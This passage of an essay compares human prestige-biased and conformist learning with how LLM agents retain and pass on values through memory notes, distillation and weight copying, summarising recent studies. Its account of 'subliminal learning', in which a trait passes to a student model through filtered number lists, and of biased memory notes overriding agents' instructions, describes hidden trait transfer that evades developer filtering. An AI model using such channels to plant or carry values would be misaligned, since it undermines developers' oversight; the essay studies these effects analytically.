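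This assumes that the value doesn't change in storage. If the model has to put it into words each evening, the rewriting may pull it back towards the prior, as in the chains of texts, and leave the agent short of the exemplar. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) kept agents' beliefs as numbers outside the model and found that every model tested distorted them when putting them into words. GPT models exaggerated beliefs in both directions, while Llama 4 Scout shifted them all downwards. The software could also hold each agent to its first belief with a chosen strength, giving it the personal anchor that Friedkin and Johnsen assumed in people.

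Deleting the file returns the agent to how it was on the first day. Its weights and instructions have not changed, so it will give the same answers in the same situation, apart from random variation.

Deletion has to reach every copy. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an audit in which deleted content leaked from another part of an agent's memory. Skill files that an agent copied from a peer could also bring a value back, and so could the other villagers. If the software wipes only one agent's notes, that agent will soon be reading messages from others that still hold the exemplar's values.

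### Tests of what lasts

In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini whose self-description said it was careful and aware of uncertainty. Tallam changed the self-description to say it was concise and decisive, and let the agent save notes from conversations with users who liked quick, confident answers. Tallam then restored the original self-description but left the notes in place. Another model rated how strongly the decisive style showed in five difficult workplace decisions. The rating was 2.0 at first, 7.0 with the new description and notes, and 5.4 after the original description was restored, so about 68 per cent of the change survived in the notes.

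This was a small pilot, with five tasks and one model. A larger follow-up with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 also found that most of the change remained, but its notes were unrelated technical questions and answers, so any added text might have had the same effect. Tallam points out that restoring the description and also clearing the notes would give the model exactly the same input as at the start, so the change would be zero by construction.

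Saved text can outweigh an agent's instructions. In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) let about 50 agents on Qwen3.5-122B post, chat and write their own memories for days of simulated time. One agent had a strongly authoritarian persona. When the researchers gave its memory to other agents but left their personas unchanged, those agents' answers on a set of personality tests moved about 60 per cent of the way towards its answers. Giving them its persona without its memory moved their answers slightly less. When the researchers restarted an agent in a running simulation with another agent's memory and recent conversation, it behaved like that other agent from its next turn.

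Alisch and colleagues used the same authoritarian donor for all twenty recipients, and a milder donor's character might show less in its notes. The notes also recorded the donor's own life rather than lessons it had copied from an exemplar. But all the agents had the same weights, so the authoritarian agent differed from the others only in text, which the researchers could move to another agent.

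An agent may need only a few notes to keep a value it copied. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) varied the share of an agent's memories that carried a bias and measured how often the agent chose worse settings for software tools. A small share of biased memories produced nearly the largest effect measured. If values behave the same way, deleting most of the notes about an exemplar might do very little to change the values the agent copied from it.

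Some of what accumulates in an agent's memory, however, is its own writing. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) had identical Qwen3 agents discuss a budget for 30 rounds and then answer an unrelated personality questionnaire. Their answers shifted by about 0.18 points more per trait than those of agents that had read the same briefing but had no discussion. Agents that spent the same number of rounds writing alone showed about three quarters of this extra shift, and the difference between discussing and writing alone was not statistically significant. Studies of value change in agents with long memories therefore need a control group that writes just as much alone.

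Removing the exemplar tests something different from removing the agent's memory. In the public goods experiment by Hu and colleagues, playing with generous programmed players mostly had no lasting effect on how much agents gave to strangers in a final game. The agents carried only a short summary of their beliefs into that game. They may never have adopted generosity as a value, or the summary may have left it out.

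None of these studies let agents copy a successful exemplar, removed the exemplar, and then followed the agents with their notes intact. So it is unknown how long the notes preserve the exemplar's values once reports about the exemplar stop and the model keeps rewriting the notes each evening. Deleting the notes would add little, since the outcome is known in advance.

### What an agent lacks that a villager has

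In Henrich and Gil-White's theory, natural selection could favour careful learners because careless ones suffered from their mistakes. A girl who learns from an unskilled hunter may spend years acquiring bad habits, and she and her children will eat less as a result. An agent that copies the wrong exemplar can lose points or even die in the simulation, but its weights don't change, so the next agent to run on the model will be no better at choosing whom to copy.

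Deference has no obvious purpose among agents either, because an agent can read everything an exemplar writes without taking up the exemplar's time. Some agents do give something up to learn, like those that spent tokens to look at a peer's choice in the study by Jha and colleagues, but the peer does not receive the tokens. Part of the reason to trust a crowd is therefore missing. When deference demands a lot of learners, a large following shows that many of them thought the hunter was worth it, whereas a language model agent gives up almost nothing by praising another.

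The third missing condition is a stake in conforming. *In Search of Machine Normativity* argues that a pattern of behaviour is a norm only if group members maintain it by affecting something that matters to one another. By its definition, an agent has a stake in something if it acts differently when that thing is threatened, whether or not it has feelings. A villager who hoards meat, for example, risks her reputation and her neighbours' help. In most tests of conformity, the "peers" are lines of text that can't respond to anything the model does, so they can't reward or punish it.

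Agents may therefore follow others for different reasons than people do. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) found that models gave more weight to answers labeled as an expert's. It notes that models face no social penalty for disagreeing, and interprets this deference as a rule of thumb they learned in training. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) compares prompts that attribute an answer to someone with prompts that contain the same answer but no speaker. If most of the effect remains without a speaker, as the title reports, much apparent conformity is a response to repeated text.

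A strong reply is that language models learned to predict an enormous amount of writing by people who had reputations to protect and experts to please, so a model that does this well may defer as people do without having any of their reasons. *In Search of Machine Normativity* calls what the model has inherited an "emulated stake", because the model acts as though approval mattered to it. An emulated stake would explain why most of the models Bito and colleagues tested conformed more when their votes were public.

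The reply makes it plausible that agents will copy prestigious exemplars, but doesn't imply that they will do so when people would. People's deference developed where it was useful, and each villager's neighbours keep correcting it. A model has what the paper calls a "statistical shadow" of that behaviour, and may defer where doing so is not useful. Later training also changes the model's deference. The paper cites work by Zhu and colleagues in which training models to follow instructions reduced conformity sharply in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, but only slightly in Mistral and Qwen2, which had conformed little to begin with.

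The paper also describes experiments by Laurito and colleagues in which models chose between descriptions of products, films and research written by people and by language models. The models preferred the machine-written descriptions more often than human raters did, so their inherited preferences can't simply reproduce human taste. An exemplar that is a language model may appeal to agents in a way the human theory doesn't predict.

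An inherited disposition to defer also doesn't solve the problem of retention. The disposition is in the weights, but the values an agent copies from a particular exemplar are still in its context or files.

### When copying does reach the weights

Developers often train one model on another's answers, a method they call distillation. They collect a successful model's answer *y* to each of many prompts *x* and adjust the weights θ of a second model, the student, to reduce

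L(θ) = −Σ log P(y | x; θ)

which makes the first model's answers more probable. The student then tends to give similar answers with an empty context and no notes. What has moved is the model prior itself.

This allows the limited influence calculated above to accumulate. Suppose agents with a permanent exemplar close 26 per cent of the gap, and developers train the next model until it reproduces those agents' answers exactly. The new prior starts 26 per cent closer to the exemplar, and agents that run on the new model close 26 per cent of what is left. Five such rounds close more than three quarters of the original gap, even if no generation of agents is especially easy to influence.

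The girl's problem with the hunter's prayer also arises in training. A developer may choose a model's answers for training because they solve programming problems, but the student model also learns their tone, their assumptions and any values they express. Developers can filter out answers that express unwanted values, but this does not always work.

Cloud, Le and colleagues showed why in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed any list that did not follow a strict format. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining lists. With GPT-4.1 nano, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal in about 60 per cent of answers, up from 12 per cent before the training, although the lists never mentioned animals.

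The effect appeared when the two models had the same origin and generally did not appear when they came from different base models. The numbers a model writes depend slightly on all of its weights, including those changed to make it love owls. A student that starts from the same weights can best imitate the numbers by changing its own weights in a similar direction, so it also picks up some of the love of owls. In a student with different weights, the same changes have different effects. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of this for a single small training step from a shared starting point.

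The most complete form of copying is population-based training, which Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues introduced in 2017. Many networks train side by side with different settings, such as how fast they learn. At intervals, the software replaces the weights of a network that is doing badly with those of one that is doing well, then slightly alters the settings before training continues. In one version, networks in the bottom fifth copy from the top fifth. The weaker network receives everything the stronger one learned, whether or not it contributed to its success, as if a struggling hunter had acquired the best hunter's entire mind, including his prayers and his views on marriage.

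Several of the predictions about humans apply again under these conditions. Success bias is now part of the procedure, which replaces the weights of poor performers with those of good ones, so a bad choice has lasting consequences. Whether this makes the population kinder still depends on what the score rewards. Unrelated values should spread with useful ones even more reliably than among people, because a network that copies another's weights takes everything from one source. An outdated value should also last longer, since correcting it requires further training rather than deleting a file.

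Conformity can return through the way models produce text. Suppose 60 per cent of the answers in the training data favour sharing and 40 per cent favour keeping. A model that learns these proportions accurately is an unbiased copier. But developers often run models at a low temperature, which makes likely answers even more likely. If each answer is treated as a single choice, the model would favour sharing 69 per cent of the time at a temperature of one half. A second model trained on those answers and run at the same temperature would do so 84 per cent of the time. Each model gives the majority answer more often than it appeared in its training data, as in Henrich and Boyd's equation, but without any social pressure.

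Similarity also matters in subliminal learning, although the student doesn't choose whom to resemble. Hidden traits should pass easily within a family of models and much less easily between families, which could keep the families different even if they all train on one another's output. Values stated openly in the text can still pass between families.

Agents that learn together can also have a real stake in what others do. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, the training software adjusts each agent's weights according to rewards that depend partly on the other agents' actions. If the others punish an agent for taking more than its share, the punishment changes how it behaves from then on. There is still no counterpart to the deference people show a skilled person in exchange for the chance to learn from them, because the software copies the winning agent's weights whether or not any other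 agent admired it.
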